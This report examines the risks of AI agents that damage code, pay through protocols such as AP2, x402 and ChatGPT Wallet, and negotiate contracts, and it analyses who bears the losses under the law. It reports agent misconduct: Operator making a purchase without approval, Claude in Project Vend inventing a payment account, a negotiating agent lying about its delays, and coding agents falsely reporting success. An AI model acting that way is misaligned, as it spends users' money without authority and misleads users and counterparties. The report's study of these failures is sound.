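The best available estimate is one visible case of hard-to-reverse damage in about 1,900 sessions. Because it is based on only 11 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 1,000 to one in 3,700, and that range doesn't account for labelling errors or damage nobody mentioned. At the central estimate, damage could be rare for each user, but a company whose developers run 10,000 sessions a month would see about five cases a month.

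Most of this damage is probably modest, because it affects code that developers can repair. The evidence on severe losses is much weaker, because published logs include few systems like PocketOS's, which had paying customers, and incident collections contain mostly the failures that someone thought worth publicising.

The trend is even less certain. Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of that decline may reflect a shift towards command-line work, which drew fewer objections per message throughout the period. Cases where agents broke instructions or falsely reported success made up a growing share of the remaining problems, but their number may not have grown. Hard-to-reverse cases were too rare to show any trend.

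Repeating these tests on each new model would show whether agents are getting better at avoiding known hazards. This would be cheap, since Wang and colleagues put the cost of running their rebuilt incidents on a new model at between $0.54 and $47. Measuring how often agents encounter those hazards in real work would require logs from the companies that run the agents, including what access each agent had and whether anyone later restored what it destroyed.

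## Shopping and payment agents that can spend money

When a coding agent damages a project, the developer can often restore it from a saved copy. A payment is harder to reverse because the money is in someone else's account. Recovering it depends on the seller's refund policy, the rules of the payment system and the law. The main schemes for letting agents pay all date from 2025 or later. The number of public payment servers has grown quickly since then, but recorded spending is still small.

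### One purchase from instruction to settlement

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards. AP2 uses signed records, called mandates, of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. It splits each record into a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the shop, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the money and goes to the payment companies.

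AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, priced at $199, as its example. If the user is there to approve the order, a card purchase goes like this:

1. The user asks the agent for the sneakers.
2. The agent puts together an order with the shop, and the shop signs it to confirm that it will supply those goods.
3. The agent chooses one of the user's cards through a credential provider, the company that supplies the payment details.
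4. **The user approves the order.** A screen that AP2 calls a "trusted surface" shows the order and the card, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check. Ordinary code must run this screen, not a language model.
5. The approval produces the two signed mandates.
6. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number and works only for this purchase.
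7. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against the order and passes the token to its payment processor.
8. The bank that issued the card accepts or declines the payment. **The user may have to approve again** if the bank, the shop or the credential provider asks for further proof.
9. The shop and the payment processor issue receipts. The money usually reaches the shop a day or more later, when the banks settle.

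Until step 8, the user can drop the purchase at no cost. After that, someone has to give the money back.

The signatures prove that the user approved this order, but not that it was what the user wanted. If the user wanted a size 8 and the agent chose a size 9, every signature will still be valid. The user's last chance to catch the mistake is at step 4, when they can read the order on the screen.

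### Buying while the user is away

AP2 also lets an agent buy after the user has left. The user approves "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished order. When the agent finds an order that meets them, it signs "closed" mandates with its own key. The shop and credential provider then check the closed mandates against the conditions. Older descriptions of AP2 call the advance conditions an "intent mandate" and the approval of a finished order a "cart mandate".

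The documentation's two examples of such requests are to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available. The agent must first state its interpretation of the request, and the user must confirm it.

For the sneakers, the open mandates allow one pair of one model from one shop, for up to $200, within an hour. AP2's *Payment Mandate* also defines limits on total spending, how often and on which dates the agent may pay, and which cards it may use. However, the format doesn't require a spending cap or an expiry time. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task.

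Some of what users want is hard to express as these limits. The payment companies can enforce the $1,000 cap on the concert tickets, but AP2 defines no condition for "close to the main stage". Unless the user approves a list of particular tickets in advance, the agent has to judge what counts as close, and a pair of distant seats at $950 would pass every check. A shop that isn't sure it can meet a request can ask the user to come back and confirm it, but it doesn't have to.

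The caps also work only if each company's software uses the same units. AP2 expresses the limit on a single payment in cents, so $200 appears as 20000. But its short example of that limit reads 100.50, which looks like dollars. Its example of a total budget reads 1000.00, with no unit specified. If one company's software wrote a $1,000 budget as 100000 cents and another's read the figure as dollars, the agent could spend $100,000. Developers would probably find this error if they tested for it.

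AP2 also has a weak safeguard against repeat purchases. To prevent an agent from using one approval for several orders, it forbids the agent to present open mandates again until the agent has received a rejection of its previous attempt. This rule relies on the agent to comply, but the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. It would be safer for the credential provider to count how often the agent has used each mandate, a record the provider needs to keep anyway if the user has set a total budget.

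### What limits the other schemes set

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed by OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, has stricter compulsory limits. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a token that works once, for one order from one merchant, and must have a maximum amount and an expiry time. The protocol's *Delegate payment* gives a sample token worth up to $100. The protocol has no equivalent of AP2's open mandate. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT, it promised that users would confirm each step before the agent acted.

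OpenAI's example sets the maximum to the order total. A cap like this stops a merchant from charging more than the user approved, but it doesn't prevent an order for the wrong product. A cap that the user sets before the agent starts shopping also limits the cost of the agent's mistakes.

Visa and Mastercard announced their programmes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, in April 2025. Both give an agent a token in place of the card number and leave the conditions largely to the cardholder and the companies involved, so there is no standard cap or expiry. Visa also has a Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops tell legitimate shopping agents from other automated visitors but doesn't govern how much an agent may spend.

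ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI developed with Visa, Mastercard and American Express, has stricter approval rules than AP2's absent mode. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase will require a security check and that the wallet will keep card details from the agent. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026) describes the check as Face ID. An agent could therefore search for concert tickets overnight but couldn't pay for them until its user woke up and completed the check.

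x402 works without cards. It lets programs pay each other in stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. An agent asks a website for something, such as a page of data. The site replies with the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required", plus a price and an address to pay. The agent's wallet software signs a transfer for that amount, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached. An intermediary service usually checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain, and the site sends the data.

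No person needs to approve x402 payments. Each signed payment names an amount and a recipient and is valid only for a short time, but x402 doesn't limit how many payments the agent makes, so the wallet's owner has to set a total budget. AP2's documentation includes a sample that combines x402 with mandates, so developers can add AP2's limits to stablecoin payments.

| Scheme | Spending cap | Expiry | Limits on sellers | Payment with the user absent |
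|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Optional, per payment and in total | Optional, though AP2 recommends a short one | Optional list | Yes, under open mandates |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Compulsory | Compulsory | One merchant, one order | No mode for it |
| Visa and Mastercard programmes | Depends on the product and the cardholder | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | Depends on the product; ChatGPT Wallet needs a check each time |
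| x402 | A set price per payment; any total budget comes from the wallet | A short window for each payment | One recipient per payment; any approved list comes from the wallet | Yes |

### A 500-dollar mistake, by card and by stablecoin

Suppose a user asks for a desk 140 centimetres wide, and the agent orders a 160-centimetre one for $500. The shop accepts returns within 30 days but charges $40 to collect the desk.

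The payment method matters only if the shop doesn't cooperate. If the agent paid by card, the shop refunds $460 to the card, and if it paid in stablecoins, the shop can send $460 back in a new transfer. Either way, the loss is $40, and the purchase would be R2 (compensable) on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, provided the shop's terms guarantee the refund.

| What happens | Paid by card | Paid in stablecoins |
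|---|---|---|
| The shop accepts the return | The user loses $40 | The user loses $40 |
| The shop refuses the return | A dispute will probably fail, because the desk matches the order | There is no bank to hear a dispute |
| The desk never arrives | A dispute will probably succeed | The user loses $500 unless the shop pays it back |

In a card dispute, the buyer asks the bank to take the payment back from the seller (a chargeback). Disputes mainly protect buyers from fraud and from sellers who don't deliver what they promised. Neither has happened when an agent orders the wrong desk from an honest shop.

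Cards may therefore help less with agents' mistakes than people expect. If 80 of 100 such orders ended in a return, 15 in a refusal and five in no delivery, the average loss would be $107 by card and $132 by stablecoin, assuming the unwanted desks are worth nothing to their buyers. These proportions are invented, and they leave out an advantage of cards, which is that some sellers will accept a return to avoid the cost of a chargeback.

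The gap is much wider if the agent pays a fraudster or sends a stablecoin payment to the wrong address. Once the blockchain has confirmed a transfer, nobody can cancel it, and the sender has to rely on the recipient to return the money. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze tokens at a particular address, usually at the request of the police or a court. A freeze can stop a thief from spending the tokens but doesn't automatically return them to the victim. A transfer to an address that nobody controls is R4 (irreversible).

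A $500 mistake through x402 is also less likely to be a single order. The average x402 payment is about 14 cents, so an agent stuck in a loop would need about 3,650 payments to lose $500, which would take about an hour at one payment a second. Each payment would be within any sensible per-purchase limit, so only a total budget or a limit on frequency would stop the loop. Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* argues that dispute rules assume one clear order and a person buying at human speed. There is no settled way to reverse a mistake when agents pay thousands of times an hour and pay other agents, who pay others in turn.

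### What became of checkout inside ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the US buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, with Shopify's merchants to follow. OpenAI also made deals with Target, Walmart and Instacart. But in January 2026, shoppers on such services could mostly buy only one product at a time, according to Modern Retail's *2026 will prove whether AI checkout is here to stay* (2026). The article also cites a survey in which only 34% of people were willing to let an AI assistant make a purchase for them.

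Few merchants joined. On 3 March, Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* reports that OpenAI removed Instant Checkout the next day.

Later that month, OpenAI said in *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* that the first version of Instant Checkout hadn't been flexible enough. Merchants would use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would focus on helping people find products. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) describes the results as lacklustre. The feature may not have been withdrawn completely, since TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reports that OpenAI's documentation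 still listed it as available to approved partners.

Instant Checkout gave the agent little authority. The user chose the product and confirmed the purchase, and the merchant handled the payment and any refund. Its withdrawal is evidence that in-chat buying was unpopular with merchants and probably with shoppers, but it is not evidence that agents had been buying the wrong things.

ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's second attempt, launched on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro who use OpenAI's "dots" agents. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Very few of them can use the wallet, and it is too new to have a meaningful sales record. Some websites block automated visitors, so the wallet will work only at shops that allow agents.

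### How much agents actually spend

Neither OpenAI nor the card networks appear to have published the total value of what agents have bought by card. Press releases about partnerships and first transactions don't indicate how much agents spend, because a pilot can succeed with a few dozen purchases. x402 payments are easier to measure because they are recorded on public blockchains.

In July 2026, Visa released a study of the x402 payment scheme that it had commissioned from Artemis, a company that analyses blockchain data, according to The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026). Artemis counted 109.6 million payments worth about $15.0 million between x402's launch in May 2025 and 21 April 2026, or about $43,000 a day. The Machine Payments Protocol, a newer scheme from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, had handled 115,000 payments worth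 about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

Visa describes the average payment on both x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals imply averages of about 14 cents and 22 cents, respectively. Perhaps most payments are tiny and a few larger ones raise the average. Forkast concludes from the same totals that very small payments make up about 95% of x402's activity, but that share can't be calculated from totals alone. The money goes mostly on things like data and computing time, and a $500 desk would be a highly unusual purchase.

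These figures leave out payments that Artemis identified as tests or wash trading (paying oneself to make a service look busy). Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that artificial payments averaged 63.94% of the total between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, and reached 90.21% on one day. Forkast puts the share at about half and cites estimates of $28,000 to $40,000 a day in real spending, close to the average from Visa's figures.

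The share may have been falling. Jun wrote in *Where you at, x402?* (13 January 2026) that it had dropped from about 90% to between 20% and 30%. This is hard to reconcile with an average of 64% over the whole period. If the share stayed at 25% after Jun wrote, it must have averaged about 80% before then, so the drop must have been recent and sudden. Artemis also keeps revising its method, so the two figures may use different classifications. It doesn't publish the details, in case wash traders learn to evade them, so outsiders can't check the result.

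The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a higher adjusted total of $19 million and an estimate that about 4,000 wallets account for 90% of the spending. That averages roughly $4,300 per wallet. Some of those wallets may belong to scripts that follow fixed rules, since an x402 payment doesn't show whether a language model decided to make it.

Agents' measured spending is therefore at most tens of millions of dollars. Americans spend more than $1 trillion a year shopping online, so $19 million is about ten minutes of their spending. Card purchases could add a good deal to this total, as could payments by agents that companies privately connect to their own payment systems. Weak sales through Instant Checkout suggest that consumers' agents, at least, were not yet buying much in early 2026.

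### Mistakes agents have made with money

In the best-known mistaken purchase, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025 to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him, although OpenAI had designed it to seek approval before a purchase. AP2 places the user's approval at the same step. A payment system that released money only with a signed approval would have stopped the purchase.

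Anthropic's Project Vend (2025) gave Claude a small shop to run in the company's office for about a month. Claude sold some goods at a loss and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. A check on the recipient would have caught the invented account, but no payment protocol would have prevented the bad prices, because Claude had the authority to set them.

Experiments suggest that agents can also err less noticeably, by buying an acceptable product instead of the best one. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), agents chose products on a mock shopping site, and moving a product to a different place on the page changed how often they picked it. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market with agents as both buyers and sellers. The buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast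 seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one.

Both experiments used models from 2025, so newer models may choose better. But a poor choice is harder to notice than a wrong delivery. A user who pays $80 for headphones that another shop sells for $65 has lost $15 and may never find out. The user also has nothing to dispute, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered at the agreed price.

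### Who bears the loss

Under US and EU payment law, who bears a loss depends heavily on whether the payment was authorised. Neither law was written with AI agents in mind, so how they apply to agents is partly guesswork. But in most cases, a user who gave an agent permission to buy would probably bear the loss if it bought the wrong thing.

In the US, the main rules for debit cards and bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. But if a consumer gives someone a card and that person spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is liable until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorised. If courts treat an agent the same way, a user who asked for a desk under $400 would have to pay for one the agent bought for $500. The rules refer to a "person", which software isn't, but a court could reach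 the same result by treating the purchase as the user's own.

The Truth in Lending Act gives credit card users stronger protection. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use and can dispute a charge for goods not delivered as agreed. Neither rule clearly covers the desk purchase, because the user had given the agent authority to buy and the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

A user whose agent was tricked by a malicious web page into paying a thief would have a better case than one whose agent misunderstood a request, because the payment looks more like fraud. Visa lists the user, the company running the agent, the model's developer and the merchant as parties who might be held responsible, and notes that clear precedents may not exist yet.

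In the EU, the Payment Services Directive requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, usually by the end of the next business day. The user normally bears no more than €50 of the loss, unless they were grossly negligent or acted fraudulently. If an agent made a wrong choice within the limits of a signed mandate, the payment would probably count as authorised. The directive also allows refunds of some authorised card payments when the buyer didn't agree to an exact amount in advance and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A user who had approved a $600 cap would struggle to argue that a $500 charge was unexpectedly high.

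EU consumer law gives buyers a more useful right. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. This covers the wrong desk whether the agent paid by card or in stablecoins. One exception is tickets for an event on a particular date, such as the concert in AP2's example. The US has no general federal right to return an online purchase, so the shop's own policy matters more there.

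Letting an agent buy while the user is absent may also conflict with EU security rules. For many online payments, these rules require the buyer's authentication to be linked to a specific amount and payee. This suits an order that the user approves on a screen, but not an open mandate for the agent to choose the price, and perhaps the shop, later. The rules exempt some payments that a merchant initiates, and companies may try to use these exemptions for agent purchases.

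Signed mandates could help either side in a dispute. If the agent paid more than the mandate allowed, the user can show that a payment company should have refused. If the agent stayed within the limits but bought the wrong thing, the shop can show that the user agreed to those limits. AP2 specifies how to verify this evidence but does not cover how to resolve disputes. Records are worse on some existing services. Modern Retail reported in January that when people bought through Perplexity, an AI search engine, the shop saw the charge as coming from a Perplexity employee.

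Regulators have so far done little to settle who pays for an agent's mistake. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying Regulation E to more kinds of digital money, including stablecoins that consumers use for payments. It withdrew the proposal that May, leaving it unclear whether people who pay this way have the same protection from errors and fraud as bank customers. In November 2025 EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on new payment rules that would give more protection to people tricked by criminals posing as their bank. That added protection would not help someone whose agent misread its instructions and bought the wrong desk, because the mistake is not that kind of fraud.

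## Agents that negotiate and conclude contracts

A shopping agent usually accepts a price the seller has set. A negotiating agent also settles the terms, and the contract can commit its user to payments for months or years. This commitment can be costly before any money has moved, and the user usually needs the other side's consent to get out of it. Some companies let software negotiate for them before language-model agents existed, and Walmart is the best-documented case.

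### What Walmart's chatbot could offer suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, around 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers to negotiate would have cost Walmart more than it gained. Walmart turned to Pactum, whose chatbot exchanges text messages with a person at the supplier. Fortune (2021) listed Wesco, an electrical equipment distributor, as another early customer and reported that the shipping group Maersk was trying the software.

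Walmart's buyers had to decide in advance what the chatbot could give away and what it should get in return. For example, if Walmart was paying a supplier in full 10 days after getthe invoice, the chatbot could ask to pay after 15, 20, 30, 45 or 60 days, and offer better termination terms or a chance to sell more to Walmart in exchange. It needed a value for each of these trades to compare, say, a 45-day deal that included a generous termination clause with a 30-day deal that didn't.

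The pilot, in Canada, covered things Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. According to ProcureCon Supply Chain, a conference for purchasing managers, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 100 suppliers Walmart had invited, against a target of 20%. Talks took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% and gained 35 more days to pay, also on average. On purchases of $100,000 a year, Walmart would save $1,500 and have about $9,600 more on hand at any given time, which the supplier would have to do without. Buyers had seldom negotiated with these suppliers before, so the chatbot clearly did better than no negotiation, but maybe not better than a skilled buyer would have.

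Suppliers don't always welcome automated negotiation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that suppliers want to compete on more than price, and that new suppliers often suspect a buyer of using automated talks only to push down existing suppliers' prices.

Walmart later extended the system to other countries, transport rates and some goods for resale. The system now negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics centre. Walmart does not appear to have said publicly who formally signs these contracts.

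Setting limits in advance also reduces the damage a single bad deal can do. The chatbot can't agree to terms worse than the worst offer Walmart authorised, and the old terms presumably stay in place if the talks fail. The greater risk is a mistake in the limits, because the chatbot could repeat it with every supplier before anyone reviews the deals.

### Who closes the deal in 2025 and 2026

Walmart's pilot came before ChatGPT, and its chatbot probably chose mainly from prepared offers and messages. A language-model agent can write its own proposals, including ones that nobody has priced. Pactum's *Understanding Agentic AI in Procurement* similarly contrasts older automation, which follows rigid rules, with the company's current agents, which Pactum says have the authority to strike a deal.

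Pactum aims its negotiating agents at routine work. One of its executives told Procurement Magazine (2025) that an agent must have "authority and autonomy" and should handle "playbook negotiations", which a team would run the same way every time. Pactum claims to create $42,000 of value for each $1 million of spending its software negotiates, or 4.2%. That is nearly three times the saving in Walmart's pilot, but "value" may include longer payment terms as well as lower prices.

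Other large companies keep a person closer to the decision. According to MIT CTL, the software at Maersk got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, but an expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used systems that MIT CTL calls semi-autonomous for maintenance and operations contracts. The chipmaker AMD uses Luminance, a legal AI product, to mark up non-disclosure agreements, though the edits don't bind anyone until both sides accept them.

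Companies that sell negotiation agents make the strongest claims about them. Zycus, which makes purchasing software, describes agents that contact suppliers, answer counteroffers within set limits and close agreements without a human buyer involved in individual transactions. It says this works for office supplies, facility management and some logistics, but gives no results from customers.

*AI Agents Execute Contract Without Human Involvement* (Miller, 2026) reported in June 2026 that agents from two projects, ClawBank and Shodai, had negotiated, drafted and executed a contract with no human signature. The agents used a Ricardian contract, a document that both people and programs can read, and linked it to a program that pays automatically once the terms are met. The article presents this as the first contract of its kind, although trading programs had been making simpler contracts with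 each other for years. The automatic payment is the new element, and it makes mistakes harder to correct because neither side can withhold payment while it disputes the terms.

Software is concluding some real supply contracts, mostly low-value and repetitive ones. There appear to be no public figures on how many of these contracts language models conclude, or on what those contracts are worth.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

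Anthropic's experiments show more clearly what goes wrong when a language model has more freedom to bargain. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, the office shop with the invented payment account mentioned earlier, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

One customer offered Claude $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind, passing up a profit of about $85. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claude announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within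 days. On an item that costs the shop $8 and normally sells for $10, a 25% discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss.

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claude could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Loss-making weeks became rare. But Anthropic still gave Claude no way to pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. The better results therefore don't show that Claude could safely have bought stock alone.

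Anthropic also added a second agent as "CEO", which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. The CEO refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses, which makes this kind of approval a poor substitute for a person's.

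The CEO missed a legal problem too. An employee proposed fixing a price now for onions in January, and the agents drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The employee would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the employee the difference, and if they cost less, the shop would receive it. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe $60. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. A spending cap wouldn't have stopped this deal, because the amount was small and the problem was the type of contract.

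### Sixty-nine people and their agents

In December 2025 Anthropic tested agents that bargained for both buyers and sellers. It gave 69 employees $100 each to spend on one another's belongings (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each person for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack. Nobody could intervene or approve a deal, an arrangement Anthropic doesn't recommend for real use.

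Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know which run was real until they had rated the results. The real run used only Opus agents, which made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants then met to exchange the goods.

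| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About two more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of deals, where 4 is balanced on a scale from 1 to 7 | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The price differences are large relative to the average price of about $20. In the real run, the average participant sold between two and three items and bought as many, so at these rates a weaker agent would cost someone about $14. Some individual gaps were much wider. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

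Random assignment makes this good evidence that the model mattered, at least among colleagues trading small items. The size of the price effect is less certain, because it was measured only in completed deals and Opus may have found better opportunities. Anthropic adds that Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiating ability.

People barely noticed the disadvantage. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. This matters for correcting mistakes, because someone who believes a price is fair won't try to renegotiate it.

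Tougher instructions made no clear difference either. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices in the interview. Anthropic acknowledges that this result is hard to reconcile with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompts do affect how well their agents perform.

Some mistakes did not involve price. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A longer interview or a quick approval from him would probably have prevented this. Another agent falsely claimed that it had replied slowly because it was busy moving house. This was harmless among colleagues, but in a commercial negotiation a false statement can make the agent's user liable.

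### Whether a deal made by software is binding

Suppose a café tells its AI purchasing agent to reorder 100 boxes of paper cups at $40 each. The agent orders 1,000 instead, which raises the bill from $4,000 to $40,000. The supplier's software accepts within seconds, and nobody at the café finds out until the boxes arrive.

In most of the US, there would be little doubt that a contract exists. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14 of the act, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", in the wording of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000). A person and a program can also form one if the person has reason to know that their own actions will cause the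 program to complete the deal. The section leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, as Ohio's version in Trellis' *Automated transaction* shows.

The act treats the café's agent as the café's tool, despite the word "agent". According to its official comments, a computer that orders goods when stock runs low binds the company, just as an employee does by typing the company's name on a purchase order.

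The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024, takes the same approach, though it has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under the law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes a system's action to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The underlying principle, according to UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025), is that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces.

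### When a mistake releases the buyer

The US act lets people cancel some mistaken transactions, but it mostly protects those dealing with someone else's software. If the café's owner had typed 1,000 instead of 100 into the supplier's automated ordering page, and the page gave no chance to correct it, the owner could cancel. The owner would have to report the error promptly, return the cups as instructed and not have used any. This protection doesn't apply when the café's own agent makes the mistake, so a business can have less protection when its agent places an order than when a person does.

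The café has another way to cancel if it and the supplier had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. Suppose the supplier had promised to ask the café's manager to confirm large orders but failed to do so. The café could cancel if it had followed its own part of the procedure and the check would have revealed the mistake.

Otherwise, the café has to rely on the general law of mistake. According to Kingsley Napley, a British law firm, when only one side was mistaken, it must usually prove that it was wrong, without fault, about an important term of the contract, and that the other side knew or had reason to know. The quantity is clearly an important term, but the supplier may argue that the café was at fault for letting an agent order without a cap. Proving what the supplier knew is harder, because its software accepted the order and no employee looked at it.

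The leading case on that problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. According to Asia Law Network, B2C2's program made 13 trades with two other users on 19 April 2017, after Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to its systems. The price was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and reversed the payments. B2C2 then sued.

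Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two other users could never have meant to pay such prices. The majority disagreed, and looked at what B2C2's programmer knew because the program could not know anything. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is formed.

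Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract, although it won its appeal on a separate claim for breach of trust (Clifford Chance, *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange*, 2020). One judge, Lord Mance, dissented and favoured a different approach to mistakes made by algorithms. Quoine was technically able to restore the balances within a day, but it had no right to do so and breached the contract by doing it. Users of some trading platforms grant that right in advance by accepting rules for reversing erroneous trades.

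Under the majority's test, the café would probably lose the dispute over the cups. Whoever programmed the supplier's ordering system most likely expected some large orders and had no plan to exploit mistaken ones. The result would change if an employee noticed the strange quantity before the system accepted the order, but not if they noticed it afterwards. The test is harder to apply when the supplier uses a language model, because no programmer decides in advance how it will answer each order. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to judge a party's state of mind in such cases, but left the matter to the courts.

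Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries can choose to leave out, might help the café more. It prevents the supplier from relying on the order if two conditions hold:

- The café could not reasonably have expected its agent to place the order.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that the café did not expect it.

If the café had bought 100 boxes every month for two years, an order for 1,000 should have looked suspicious, which helps meet the second condition. The first condition could be harder to meet if the agent's maker had warned customers to check quantities. The supplier's terms can also exclude article 8.

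### False statements by a chatbot

The supplier might also have made a statement that it has to honor. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling because it comes from a small-claims tribunal. Air Canada never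 explained how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline failed to take reasonable care over a statement and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. It did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract. A café could try the same argument if the supplier's chatbot had promised that the café could return unopened boxes, although the tribunal based the airline's duty partly on Moffatt being a consumer.

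The principle could also work against the café. If its agent had explained the large order by inventing nine new branches, the supplier would have had good reason to believe the quantity was right, and the café would find it much harder to claim that the supplier should have spotted the mistake.

### What the extra 900 boxes would cost

A buyer bound by a contract doesn't always have to take and pay for everything in it. The café can refuse the unwanted boxes and compensate the supplier for breaking the contract. Under US sales law, the supplier can generally recover what it loses by reselling the boxes for less. If it had enough stock to supply both the café and the new buyer, it may claim its lost profit instead.

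| What happened | Can the café escape? | Likely cost, apart from legal fees |
|---|---|---|
| The café withdraws the order before the supplier accepts | Yes | Nothing |
| The supplier's terms allow cancellation for a 10% fee | Yes | $3,600 on the 900 extra boxes |
| The supplier skipped an agreed confirmation step | Yes, if the step would have revealed the error | Returning the cups |
| An employee of the supplier saw the mistake before accepting | Probably | Returning the cups |
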